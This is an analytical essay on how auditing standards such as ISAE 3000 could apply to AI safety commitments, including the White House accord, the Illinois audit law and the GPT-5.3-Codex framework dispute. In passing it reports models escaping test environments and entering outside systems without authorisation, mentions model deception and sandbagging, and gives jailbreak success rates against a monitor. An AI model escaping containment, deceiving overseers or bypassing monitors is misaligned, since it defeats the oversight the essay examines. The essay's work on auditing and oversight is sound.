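# Applying financial and sustainability assurance standards to AI safety commitments

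## What assurance is and what AI developers have promised

Assurance is work in which an independent practitioner measures something against stated criteria and gives a conclusion that others can rely on. The audit of a company's annual accounts is the best-known kind. Accountants also apply this method to claims that have little to do with money, such as how much carbon dioxide a cement maker released last year or whether a payroll company keeps its clients' data secure, and have written international standards for doing so.

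AI developers have now promised something similar for safety. On 29 September 2026, six companies signed an accord at the White House, agreeing to have outsiders assess the safety controls on their most advanced models. In early December they agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of that month. An Illinois law will require the largest developers to have a yearly independent audit from 2028. A financial auditor checks a company's accounts against accounting standards that the company did not write, but nobody has yet settled what an AI safety auditor should check a developer against.

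Some of the criticism so far has concerned who does the audit rather than the criteria they use. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, an opinion article for Fortune, objected that the White House accord does not specify who may carry out the assessments, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest, so two developers could keep the same promise with assessments of very different rigour. Desai runs Schellman, a firm that sells AI assurance, and would presumably benefit from rules that favour accredited assessors. The objection is still sound, and it also applies to the choice of criteria. Two equally competent and independent auditors could reach opposite conclusions about the same developer if one measured its controls against the developer's own policy and the other against the practice of its most careful competitor.

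### The five parts of an assurance engagement

The general rules come from the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), an independent body that writes standards for auditors. Under its *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013) and the accompanying framework, an assurance engagement has five parts.

An assurance engagement has three parties: a responsible party, who answers for the thing being examined, called the subject matter; a practitioner, who examines it; and intended users, the people the practitioner expects to use the report. The benchmarks for measuring the subject matter are called criteria, and they must be suitable, meaning relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable. The practitioner judges whether there is enough evidence and whether it is relevant and reliable. The practitioner then writes a conclusion, which conveys either reasonable assurance or a lower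 level that accountants call limited assurance.

Two invented cases show how the parts fit together.

| Part | An emissions claim | An AI safety claim |
|---|---|---|
| Three parties | A cement maker, an audit firm, the cement maker's investors and lenders | An AI developer, an outside auditor, the developer's customers and regulators |
| Subject matter | Greenhouse gases from the company's plants during one year | The developer's pre-release testing during one year |
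| Criteria | The Greenhouse Gas Protocol, a published method for counting emissions | The testing clauses in the developer's own safety policy |
| Evidence | Fuel invoices, meter readings, kiln records | Dated test logs, release records, sign-offs, interviews with testers |
| Written conclusion | Whether the reported tonnage is free from material error | Whether the developer ran the required tests before each release |

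Suppose the cement maker reports 1.2 million tonnes. The practitioner recalculates part of that figure from the fuel records and looks for plants that the company left out. The IAASB uses "misstatement" to mean any difference between what the company reported and what a proper measurement against the criteria would have given. This includes omissions, such as a kiln the company forgot to count.

Much of the AI case works the same way. Suppose the developer states that it tested all five models it released during the year for their ability to help make biological weapons, and that it finished each test before release. The auditor lists the releases using deployment records rather than the developer's own list, then checks that each model's tests were finished before its release date. If a model was released on a Tuesday and its tests finished that Thursday, the statement is wrong, and the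 auditor can see this without knowing anything about machine learning.

The problem is in the row for criteria. The cement maker uses the Greenhouse Gas Protocol, which it did not write and which its competitors can also use, while the AI developer wrote its own safety policy and can rewrite it. If the policy promises only "appropriate testing", the auditor can establish exactly what the developer did but has no standard to compare it with.

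ISAE 3000 also distinguishes attestation engagements from direct engagements. In an attestation engagement, someone other than the practitioner, normally the company, does the measuring, and the practitioner checks the result. In a direct engagement, the practitioner does the measuring. The cement maker's case is an attestation engagement because the company worked out its own tonnage. Audits under the White House accord and the Illinois law look more like direct engagements, since neither requires a developer to publish an overall statement of compliance for the auditor to check. This is slightly awkward because the IAASB wrote the detailed requirements of ISAE 3000 for attestation engagements and left practitioners to adapt them for direct ones. An auditor could rely more directly on those requirements by first asking the developer's management to sign a specific written statement, like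 the one in the example above.

Accountants do plenty of paid work that is not assurance. ISAE 3000 excludes consulting, tax return preparation, and agreed-upon procedures, in which the practitioner carries out listed checks and reports the findings without giving an opinion. A practitioner who accepts an assurance engagement but cannot get the evidence for any useful conclusion must decline to give one, or resign where the law allows.

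Writers on AI often blur four terms that an auditor has to keep separate. Assurance is any engagement with the five parts above. In accountants' strict usage, an audit is an assurance engagement that gives a positive opinion on financial statements, but legislators and AI companies apply the word to almost any outside check. Certification is a certifying body's decision, usually valid for a fixed term, that a product or organisation meets a published standard. A model evaluation tests what a model does or can do, such as how often it complies with dangerous requests, and produces a measurement.

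Commercial products already combine accountants' assurance with certification and technical testing. Desai describes a joint offering from the AICPA, the American accountants' professional body, and the company AIUC. It pairs a SOC 2 examination, which is an accountant's report on a company's controls over matters such as data security, with a certification that includes technical tests of AI agents and a new round of testing every quarter. Such a bundle is fine as long as readers know which part supports which claim.

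### ISAE 3000 and ISSA 5000

ISAE 3000 is the general standard for assurance on anything other than historical financial information. The IAASB issued the first version in 2003 and the current one in December 2013, for assurance reports dated on or after 15 December 2015. Its rules on planning, evidence and reporting are deliberately general, so they can apply equally well to water use or data-centre controls. Where the IAASB has written a standard for a particular subject, the practitioner applies that as well. Practitioners need not be accountants, but they must follow ethical and quality-control rules at least as demanding as those for accountants.

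Governments began to make assurance of sustainability reporting compulsory, and the IAASB issued a dedicated standard, ISSA 5000, in November 2024. It takes effect for periods beginning on or after 15 December 2026. The IAASB's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2025) explains that ISAE 3000 will then no longer apply to sustainability work, except in jurisdictions that have not yet adopted ISSA 5000. Practitioners who continue to use ISAE 3000 in those jurisdictions cannot claim to comply with the international standards. The IAASB is withdrawing ISAE 3410, its separate standard for greenhouse gas statements, on the same date.

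For everything else ISAE 3000 stays in force, as the IAASB's *Sustainability Assurance ISSA 5000*, a fact sheet on the new standard, confirms. An accountant who took on a developer's safety testing tomorrow would therefore work under ISAE 3000 or a national equivalent. (A developer that put safety information inside its sustainability report might bring that part under ISSA 5000, which applies to sustainability information however a company presents it.)

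ISSA 5000 is still the better source of ideas. The older standard gives a practitioner the basic structure of an engagement. ISSA 5000 deals with difficulties that any auditor of AI safety will soon meet: how to decide whether an error in prose is material, what evidence to seek for estimates and statements about the future, and how to get evidence from other companies on which the reporting company depends. An AI developer's safety documents consist largely of prose and forecasts, and outside testers hold some of the evidence.

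### The Seoul commitments and the safety frameworks

AI developers made their first promises of any detail at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. Sixteen companies, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI, agreed to the voluntary Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and others joined later. The industry uses "frontier" to mean the most capable general-purpose models of the day.

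Each company promised to assess the risks of its frontier models throughout their life, including before deployment. It would set thresholds at which severe risks "would be deemed intolerable" unless adequately reduced, and set out how it would keep risks below those thresholds and what it would do if a model crossed one. In the extreme case, the companies committed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". They also promised to assign internal responsibility and resources for these commitments, and to be open about how they were carrying them out, except where openness would increase risk or reveal commercially sensitive information out of proportion to the public benefit.

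In the Seoul text, the companies agreed to explain "how, if at all" external actors take part in assessing their risks and their adherence to their own policies. They did not promise an outside audit, so a company that involved no external actors would meet this commitment by saying so.

One undertaking set a deadline for each company to publish a safety framework, a policy on how it identifies, tests for and manages severe risks from its models. The deadline was the next summit, which France held in February 2025. A few developers already had a framework. Anthropic had published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, OpenAI its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind its Frontier Safety Framework days before the Seoul meeting.

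The frameworks use different terms but have much the same structure. The developer names a dangerous capability, such as giving real help to a novice who wants to make a biological weapon, and describes the level at which it becomes a serious danger. It commits to testing its models for that level and sets out the safeguards it will put in place if a model reaches it. It then reports results in a system card, the document that accompanies a model's release. For an auditor, the framework provides the criteria, and the subject matter is what the developer's staff did. Because each company sets its own thresholds and amends them when it sees fit, an auditor must first establish which version of the framework was in force on which dates.

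### The White House accord

The accord of 29 September 2026 is titled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", but the administration calls it the White House Accord on Super Intelligence because President Trump prefers "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence". Trump signed it with Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Sundar Pichai for Google, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Jensen Huang for the chipmaker Nvidia, Greg Brockman for OpenAI and Elon Musk for xAI. It followed a series of embarrassing incidents. Mascellino (2026) recounts in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that Anthropic had reported four cases in which its models reached the internet from a test environment and got into other organisations' systems without authorisation, and that OpenAI and Meta had disclosed testing incidents of their own.

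The companies committed themselves to four layers of control. The operative words appear in the Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026):

1. "robust internal controls to monitor the capabilities and alignment of their models", where alignment means roughly how well a model's behaviour matches what its developer wants. The controls cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and should also ensure that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".
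2. An internal team to make sure that the controls work and "that any issues are remediated".
3. "an independent external auditor or evaluator", who assesses "whether the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended".
4. An "independent committee of the board of directors", which oversees the work and receives reports from the people running the controls and from the internal and external auditors.

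This structure will be familiar to anyone who has worked with internal controls, but the wording of the external assessment leaves a gap. Accountants who report on controls commonly assess both whether a control's design is good enough for its purpose and whether the control operated as designed. "Operating as intended" covers only whether it operated. A monitoring system designed to check one conversation in ten thousand is operating as intended when it does so, even if that is too few to serve its purpose. The phrase "auditor or evaluator" is also loose, since a company could hire a laboratory that tests models well but has never examined a control.

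The accord has no legal force. Trump called it "morally binding", according to Basu (2026) in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, while Amodei told reporters it was only "a start". The text leaves room for later legislation, and the signatories promised to keep the commitments whether or not any follows. Londono (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, welcomed the accord as a path to a standard of self-regulation, with other questions about governing frontier AI still open. Mascellino reports that the companies also agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices. If shared criteria for these audits emerge, they may well come from those meetings. Such criteria would at least make the companies comparable with one another, though the companies under audit would have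 written them.

The September text contained no dates, but the companies supplied some after a meeting with the administration's AI task force (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal monitoring team, hire an external auditor, and announce a roadmap and timeline for its technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls in place and will aim to have its independent board committee meet to review compliance. The pledges are still voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

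Oddly, the auditor is due in December, a month before the minimum standards. ISAE 3000 requires a practitioner to judge, before accepting an engagement, whether suitable criteria exist. A careful firm would find that hard to do for standards not due until January. It could sign a general contract and settle the terms of the assurance work later, or it could help write the standards, but then it would be auditing its own work.

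A smaller question is which company made the promise. Stan lists SpaceX among the six companies, while the September reports list xAI in its place. Both are Musk's companies. An auditor would need to know which legal entity is the responsible party before asking it for anything.

Developers have made more promises since. In November 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and the French developer Mistral signed President Macron's Paris Call for AI Safety, which includes a promise of shutdown mechanisms, though the French group CeSIA complained that the text lacks enforcement (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*). Early in December, several developers, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia and Microsoft, agreed to ten "Dumfries House Principles" drafted by the Ditchley Foundation (LaCasse, *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*). Microsoft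 is party to the Seoul, Paris and Dumfries House texts but did not sign the White House accord, so an auditor may first need to list what each developer has agreed to.

### The Illinois audit law

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* on 6 July 2026. California and New York already had transparency and safety laws for large developers, but Illinois was the first US state to require an independent audit (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and its framework and audit duties start a year later.

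The Act defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. The audit duty applies to "large frontier developers", which together with their affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. The Act targets catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a kind the Act lists, such as expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or a model escaping the control of its developer or user.

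From 1 January 2028, a large developer must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework for managing these risks. The framework must describe how the developer "approaches" ten topics, including its thresholds for dangerous capabilities, its mitigations, its use of third parties to assess risk, the security of unreleased models, and the risks from using its models internally. With each new model, the developer must also publish a report summarising its risk assessments and their results.

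The audit duty begins on the same day, or 90 days after a developer first becomes large enough, whichever is later. Every year the developer must retain a third party for "an independent audit of compliance with the requirements of this Section". The auditor needs demonstrated competence, including experience of employing or contracting with experts in the safety of frontier models, and neither side may have a financial interest in the other. The auditor's report must contain:

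- a description of whether the developer has "substantially complied";
- any material deviations, with an explanation of each and recommendations for improvement;
- a detailed assessment of the developer's internal controls, including whether it has designated and empowered senior people to run them;
- a list of the people who worked on the audit, their conflicts of interest, and the auditor's procedures for managing such conflicts;
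- the method of the audit and the nature of the information that the auditor reviewed;
- the signature of the lead auditor, certifying the results.

The developer must give the auditor all materials reasonably needed for the work, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. It may require the auditor to read them on its premises and may restrict note-taking and copying. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and the Attorney General.

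The audit clause is limited to "this Section" of the Act, so it is narrower than the audit of compliance with the Act's obligations that Levi and colleagues describe. That section covers the framework, the reports on new models, the audit itself and a ban on misleading statements. The duty to report serious incidents to the state within 72 hours and the protection of whistleblowers are outside it. An auditor would examine incidents only indirectly, through the framework, which has to describe how the developer identifies and responds to them.

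The audit must also follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". In the United States, "generally accepted auditing standards" ordinarily refers to the rules for auditing financial statements, and accountants do other assurance work under separate attestation standards. The legislators probably meant the phrase loosely. The clause does not name ISAE 3000 or any other standard, or specify the level of assurance or the period the audit should cover, so the first auditors will have to choose all three or agree on them with the developer.

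Only the Attorney General can sue over breaches of these duties, and the civil penalties run up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. The maximum for a first violation is less than 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue for even the smallest company subject to the audit duty. The emergency management agency can itself levy $1,000 a day on a developer that does not file a separate yearly statement of its identity and ownership, or does not correct false information in it. The larger penalties apply to a developer that fails to have the audit done, makes a materially false or misleading statement about its compliance (unless the statement was reasonable and in good faith), or "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework". The last ground lets the state enforce a company's voluntary commitments. It may also lead the company's lawyers to draft commitments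 that are difficult to break, since the Act requires a developer to describe its approach to each topic but leaves the content of that approach almost entirely to the developer.

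## Testing whether a safety commitment is specific enough to audit

Before taking on an assurance engagement, a practitioner has to decide whether it is possible at all. The IAASB lists the conditions in ISAE 3000 under the name of preconditions, and the practitioner checks them using preliminary knowledge and conversations with the company:

- The parties' roles are suitable. Someone at the developer should accept responsibility for the testing or controls in question, ideally in writing.
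- The subject matter is identifiable, and people can measure it consistently. "The developer's safety culture" would struggle to qualify, but "the weapons tests on the five models the developer released in 2026" should have no trouble.
- The criteria are suitable.
- The intended users will have access to the criteria.
- The practitioner expects to obtain enough evidence for a conclusion.
- The conclusion will appear in a written report.
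- The engagement has a rational purpose.

Evidence may be harder to get than a developer expects. The IAASB gives four examples of why evidence that should exist may be unavailable: the practitioner's late appointment, the company's document retention policy, poor information systems, or a company-imposed restriction. If a signatory of the White House accord hires its auditor on the December deadline that Stan reported, the auditor cannot watch tests the developer ran in March and will have to rely on whatever logs the developer kept.

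The rational purpose condition is meant to catch engagements that would produce a correct report of little use to anyone. The practitioner considers how much room the criteria leave for bias, who selected them, what the company has excluded and why, and whether the company mainly wants to attach the practitioner's name to its product. A developer might, for instance, ask for assurance on its biological tests alone in a year when its cybersecurity tests went badly. ISAE 3000 allows an engagement to cover only part of a subject, but the practitioner may need to ask whether the company is leaving out something more important with a worse result.

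If a precondition is missing, the practitioner asks the company for changes and declines the engagement if the company cannot make them. A practitioner who is legally obliged to accept may go ahead, but the report must then not refer to ISAE 3000. A private firm probably could not use this exception under the Illinois law, which obliges large developers to hire an auditor but does not oblige any particular firm to take the work. A developer also cannot make a vague commitment auditable by asking for limited assurance, because the criteria must be suitable for both limited and reasonable assurance. The practitioner can instead accept the engagement only for the commitments that have suitable criteria, and state in the report that the others are not covered.

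### The five characteristics of suitable criteria

ISAE 3000 rules out vague descriptions of expectations as criteria. It lists five characteristics of suitable criteria, and a commitment can meet some of these better than others.

Criteria are relevant when the resulting information helps the intended users make decisions. Suppose a developer promises to hold a safety meeting before each release. An auditor could confirm from the calendar that every meeting took place, but this would not help a customer decide whether to use the model. The promise would become relevant if the developer committed to having a named committee review the results of the dangerous-capability tests before each release and record a decision to release, restrict or delay the model.

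Criteria are complete when they do not omit factors that could reasonably affect users' decisions. A promise to "test every model before public release" omits models used only by the developer's staff and previews for selected customers, either of which could do harm. A better wording is "We will test every model before anyone outside the team that built it can use it, and publish a list of any exceptions." Laws can be incomplete too. When OpenAI disclosed in 2026 that its models had broken out of their test environment, the incident fell outside California's disclosure and enforcement rules, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. An auditor who used only those rules as criteria could have given OpenAI a clean report for the period.

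AI commitments probably fail most often on reliability. Criteria are reliable when different practitioners, using them in similar circumstances, would get reasonably consistent results. The accord's "robust internal controls" do not meet this test, because one auditor might accept a monthly review of suspicious conversations as robust and another might expect automatic blocking. A developer could instead promise that an automated monitor will screen every conversation and that a trained reviewer will examine each flagged conversation within 24 hours. A simple way to check a draft is to give two colleagues the same records and ask each separately whether the developer complied.

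Neutral criteria produce information that is free from bias, and even a precise commitment can fail to be neutral. Suppose a developer promises that its filter will block 99 per cent of dangerous requests, then picks the sample of requests after seeing which ones the filter catches. Any two auditors would calculate the same percentage, but it would overstate how well the filter works. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) reports that one monitor for cyber misuse caught 77.8 per cent of the risky user prompts in a set that OpenAI had deliberately filled with hard cases, including some that an earlier version had missed. An easier set would presumably have given a higher figure. To be neutral, a commitment should fix the sample, or the method of drawing it, before the test and require the developer to report every result.

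Finally, the intended users must be able to understand the resulting information. For a safety commitment, they may be civil servants or corporate customers with no background in machine learning. They might not understand "Cyber-High models ship with tier-two mitigations absent LRA" (an invented example), even if it is clear to the people who wrote it. The developer could instead write, "If a model can attack a well-defended network without human help, we will not release it until the safeguards listed below are running." The developer would still have to define "well-defended", but readers would know what the commitment covers.

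The IAASB leaves the relative weight of the five characteristics to professional judgment. It also notes that criteria suitable for one audience may not suit another. For example, a threshold that refers to classified weapons information might work well in a report for a government laboratory but be useless in one for the public.

### Who wrote the criteria

Under ISAE 3000, a practitioner may presume that criteria are suitable if a law or regulation prescribes them and nothing indicates otherwise. The same presumption covers criteria issued by a recognised body of experts that follows a transparent due process, if they are relevant to what users need to know. The IAASB calls both kinds "established criteria". The Greenhouse Gas Protocol used by the cement maker is the kind of published method a practitioner would hope to find.

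Criteria that a developer writes itself are not presumed suitable. The developer has decided what counts as success and may, without any bad faith, have chosen something it was already doing. The practitioner therefore has to consider whether the criteria would produce a report that misleads its users. The IAASB considers it desirable for the intended users or the party that hired the practitioner to acknowledge that the criteria suit the users' purposes. If the developer hired the practitioner, its own acknowledgement is worth very little, and one from a regulator or a large customer would be worth more. The IAASB also regards an engagement as more likely to have a rational purpose if users helped select the criteria.

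Mascellino reported that the accord's signatories have agreed to develop standards together, but it is less obvious how to treat these standards. The IAASB lists criteria "developed collectively by a group that does not follow a transparent due process" separately from those of recognised expert bodies, and does not count them as established. Standards that six companies developed in private would fall into this category, even if all six adopted them. The companies could change this by publishing drafts and answering outside comments.

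The Illinois Act prescribes some criteria directly, such as the topics that a developer's framework must address, and an auditor can presume that those criteria are suitable. The Act also requires each developer to comply with its own framework, but the framework's content probably does not count as established criteria merely because a statute refers to it.

Readers must also have access to the criteria, or they cannot tell what the practitioner measured. A company can publish them, include them in its own statement, or have the practitioner set them out in the assurance report. Criteria that everyone already understands, such as those for measuring time in hours and minutes, do not need to be published. Criteria may also be available only to a restricted group, such as the parties to a contract, but the practitioner must then alert readers to this in the report.

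AI developers have good reasons to keep some safety details private. OpenAI's system card, for example, summarizes an internal report on the model's safeguards but leaves out details that might help attackers. Auditors can work with confidential evidence, as financial auditors do every day, but confidential criteria are a bigger problem. If the developer states the required strength of a safeguard only in an internal document, the public learns almost nothing from reading that the safeguard "met the criteria". The developer should publish the required result and withhold only the details that would help someone defeat the safeguard.

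If a practitioner discovers after accepting the work that the criteria are unsuitable, ISAE 3000 requires the practitioner to consider withdrawing, if the law allows it. A practitioner who continues cannot give a clean report and must instead give a qualified conclusion, an adverse conclusion or a disclaimer. A qualified conclusion is favourable except for a stated problem, an adverse conclusion means that the information is wrong in a way that matters throughout, and a disclaimer means that the practitioner gives no conclusion. If the criteria are likely to mislead users, the practitioner gives a qualified or adverse conclusion, depending on how serious and widespread the problem is. Otherwise, the practitioner gives a qualified conclusion or a disclaimer.

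### GPT-5.3-Codex and the meaning of "in conjunction with"

On 5 February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software and the first it treated as having "High" cybersecurity capability under its Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, soon accused the company of breaking its own rules. Nolan (2026) reported both sides in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*.

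The Midas Project complained that OpenAI's framework requires extra safeguards for a model with High cybersecurity capability, and that OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place before deployment. These safeguards are meant to stop the model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish, so the Midas Project was in effect also accusing OpenAI of breaking the law.

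OpenAI replied that the Midas Project had misread the framework, though it called the wording "ambiguous". OpenAI reads the framework as requiring the extra safeguards only for a model that has High cybersecurity capability "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work alone for long stretches. It said that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown such autonomy in proxy tests and that its internal experts, including its Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed this. OpenAI also said it was "confident in our compliance with frontier safety laws".

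Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the same documents and wrote that the requirement "doesn't look ambiguous to me". The Midas Project argued that even if the rules were ambiguous, OpenAI should have clarified them before the release. It also doubted that the company could show the model lacked autonomy, because an earlier, weaker OpenAI model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks independently. The California Attorney General's office would not confirm or deny an investigation.

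An auditor would have had trouble with this clause on either reading. If the extra safeguards depend on long-range autonomy, someone has to decide whether the model has it, and OpenAI acknowledged in the system card that it had no robust tests or thresholds for that. The same card reports that testers at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation saw the model continue to make progress on difficult cyber tasks after tens of hours of analysis. Without a threshold, two competent auditors could disagree indefinitely about whether this amounts to long-range autonomy.

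If the safeguards were required for every model with High cybersecurity capability, OpenAI would have had a weak case for compliance. It was monitoring the model's internal use only after the fact, and it wrote in the card that such monitoring would not be adequate for a formal report on safeguards against the risks of internal deployment. Whether OpenAI had complied therefore probably depended on which reading was used.

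The developer might claim the right to make that choice because it wrote the words and knows best what it meant. It can settle the meaning for future releases, but it should not be able to do so for a release that has already happened. OpenAI offered its clarification in the system card that accompanied the model, so outsiders could not see it before the conduct it was supposed to govern. An enforceable answer would have to come from a court, if the Attorney General brought a case.

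ISAE 3000 makes the auditor responsible for judging whether criteria are suitable, and a clause with two plausible readings that give opposite results does not allow consistent measurement. The auditor should ask the developer to choose one reading and publish it before the period under examination begins. If it is too late for that, the auditor should set out the facts under both readings and give no conclusion on the clause. Adopting the developer's preferred reading without disclosing it would call the auditor's independence into question.

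### Gemini 2.5 Pro and the missing deadline

Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available on 25 March 2025, free to anyone, without a model card (another name for a system card). Fortune (2025) reported in April that critics saw this as a breach of promises Google had made to the US government in 2023 and at the Seoul summit. According to a timeline of the dispute by the campaign group PauseAI, Google's head of product for Gemini explained on 3 April that the company considered the model an "experimental" release. Google published a short card some weeks later, which one AI governance expert called "meager".

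In an August 2025 open letter published by PauseAI (2025), British lawmakers accused Google of failing to provide the transparency that paragraph VIII of the Seoul commitments required. They also complained that the card contained no substantive detail about outside evaluations, and that Google had refused to tell journalists whether the UK's AI Security Institute had taken part.

Google DeepMind told Fortune (2025) that it stood by its testing and reporting and was fulfilling its public commitments, including those made at Seoul. A spokesperson told TIME that the UK institute and other outside testers take part in "rigorous safety checks" on its models, and that Gemini 2.5 was "no exception". Google also said it gave the institute the model only after the March release.

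People disagreed about what Google had promised to do and by when, though almost nobody disputed when the model and its card came out. One question is whether an "experimental" release counts as deployment. It is hard to call it anything else if anyone can use the model for free, but the Seoul text left Google room to argue. Another is when the company had to publish the card. The Seoul companies promised "public transparency" without a deadline for each model, so an auditor could report that the card came weeks after the release but could not call it late against that text alone.

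The lawmakers had a better case on outside testing. The companies had promised to explain "how, if at all" external actors were involved, and for months Google declined to say. Its defenders could still point out that the commitment sets no date for the explanation. Wording such as "we will publish a model card no later than the day anyone outside the company can use the model" would have prevented most of this dispute.

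### Grading three commitments

The table applies the five characteristics to three promises. The first, from the Seoul commitments, is to explain how outsiders are involved. The second, from the White House accord, is to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator", as the Free Press Journal published it. The third, from OpenAI's Preparedness Framework as summarised by Fortune (2026), is not to release a model that OpenAI rates "high" in any risk area without first implementing safeguards to mitigate the risk.

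| Characteristic | Seoul: explain "how, if at all" outsiders take part | Accord: partner with an external auditor | OpenAI: no release of a High model without safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | Partial. Users learn who took part, though not what they found. | Pass. Users want to know whether controls work. | Pass. The clause governs the release decision itself. |
| Completeness | Fail. A company need not say which models outsiders saw, or when. | Fail. The clause leaves out how well the company designed its controls. | Partial. It covers release but not use by the company's own staff. |
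| Reliability | Partial. Auditors could agree on whether an explanation exists, but not on how much detail is enough. | Fail. "Partner with" and "independent" could each mean several things. | Partial. OpenAI defines High, but how strong must the safeguards be? |
| Neutrality | Fail. The company chooses what to mention. | Fail. The company decides what its controls are intended to do. | Partial. OpenAI sets the thresholds and rates its own model. |
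| Understandability | Pass. | Partial. Readers may assume that an "auditor" follows auditing standards. | Partial. A reader needs the definition of High. |

These grades are judgments, and another auditor could reasonably set several of them one step higher or lower. OpenAI's clause gets the best grades largely because the company attached a definition and tests to the word "High". The accord's clause gets the worst, even with the hiring deadline that the companies added in December. An auditor using OpenAI's clause today would first have to confirm its current text, because The Next Web reported that the company was rewriting its safety rules in August 2026.

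### Rewriting OpenAI's clause as a criterion

OpenAI's clause is the easiest of the three to fix, and its system card supplies some of the detail needed. OpenAI describes a model with High cybersecurity capability as one that removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations, for instance by automating complete attacks on reasonably well-protected targets. Nobody can directly observe a model removing these bottlenecks before its release, so the company relies on three tests: professional-level hacking puzzles; CVE-Bench, a benchmark of real vulnerabilities in web applications; and Cyber Range, a simulated network in which the model attempts a whole attack.

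An auditable version of the clause, limited to cybersecurity, might have these parts:

- Actor: the developer's head of safety.
- Action: sign a report confirming that every safeguard listed in the framework is running on the model.
- Trigger: the model meets the developer's published thresholds on all three tests, or the developer decides for any other reason to treat it as High.
- Deadline: before anyone outside the company can use the model, apart from testers named in the report.
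- Record: the dated test results, the signed report and the log showing who had access to the model and when.
- Failure: outside use began before the signature, a listed safeguard was off when it began, the developer had not run all three tests by then, or any of the records is missing.

Two of these details are easy to get wrong. A trigger that depends on test results never fires if the developer never runs the tests, so failing to test must itself count as a failure. The exemption for testers is necessary because OpenAI gave government institutes in the United States and Britain early access to GPT-5.3-Codex. A rule against all outside access would have penalised the company for something most people would like it to do.

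GPT-5.3-Codex would have met this trigger, as it was the first OpenAI model to pass the thresholds on all three tests. The auditor would then only need to compare the date the head of safety signed with the date outside access began, and check the logs to see whether the safeguards were on, so two auditors with the same records should reach the same answer.

However, they would be answering a smaller question, because OpenAI's clause is about mitigating a risk and the rewritten one is only about whether listed safeguards are running. The system card shows that a safeguard can be running and still be bypassed. People hired by OpenAI to attack its main cyber monitor found six complete "universal jailbreaks" in 1,375 hours, meaning methods of getting forbidden output on every one of a set of test requests. Britain's AI Security Institute developed its own universal jailbreak in only about ten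 hours, and it worked on 77.8 per cent of test requests when given up to 200 attempts at each.

OpenAI judged that the jailbreaks its own testers found did not justify holding back the release, given the other safeguards, and said it would fix the problems. That may have been sensible, also because the hired attackers worked with earlier models rather than the final one. But a worried customer would most want to know whether safeguards with known holes "mitigate" the risk, and under the rewritten criterion the auditor would record a pass without considering that question.

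The new trigger also leaves less room for judgment. OpenAI regards passing all three tests as necessary but not sufficient for High capability, and treated the model as High because it could not rule the capability out. The tests have known gaps, since CVE-Bench covers only web applications and the simulated network has no defenders trying to catch the intruder. A model that is dangerous in some other way might never meet the thresholds, and a developer under commercial pressure could raise them. The words "or the developer decides for any other reason" allow a company to be more cautious, but an auditor could not fault one that chose not to be.

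A developer could keep the broad promise in its framework as a statement of what the safeguards are for, and list the narrow criterion beneath it. The auditor's report should then name the narrow criterion and state that the report gives no assurance on the broad promise. The narrow criterion makes the commitment easier to audit, but without this statement readers could think the audit covered the broad promise too.

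### How far AI audits share criteria

Researchers proposed remedies before the companies promised any audits, and before the accord and the Illinois law. In 2024, Khoa Lam and colleagues modelled a "criterion audit" of algorithms on financial auditing, using New York City's rules on hiring software as their worked example. The same year, Jide Alaga, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung published a rubric for grading AI safety frameworks from A to F on seven criteria, including credibility, robustness and transparency. Lam and colleagues wrote for auditors, whereas the rubric is for judging a framework's quality, not whether a developer followed it.

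A more recent literature survey, *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, 2026), suggests there was little agreement to build on. It started from 4,259 documents on AI auditing and kept the 58 that examined how an AI model interacts with other software, its users or its surroundings, for example when doctors use a diagnostic tool on a ward.

Those 58 documents contained more than 28 different approaches to auditing and 33 different qualities to assess, such as fairness, robustness and trust. The average document covered seven qualities, and one covered eighteen. Fewer than 5 per cent, or at most two documents, referred to an established standard or certification. Over half did not specify an auditor's role, and nearly three-quarters relied on internal auditing. About two-thirds proposed or conceptualised an audit rather than applying an existing method.

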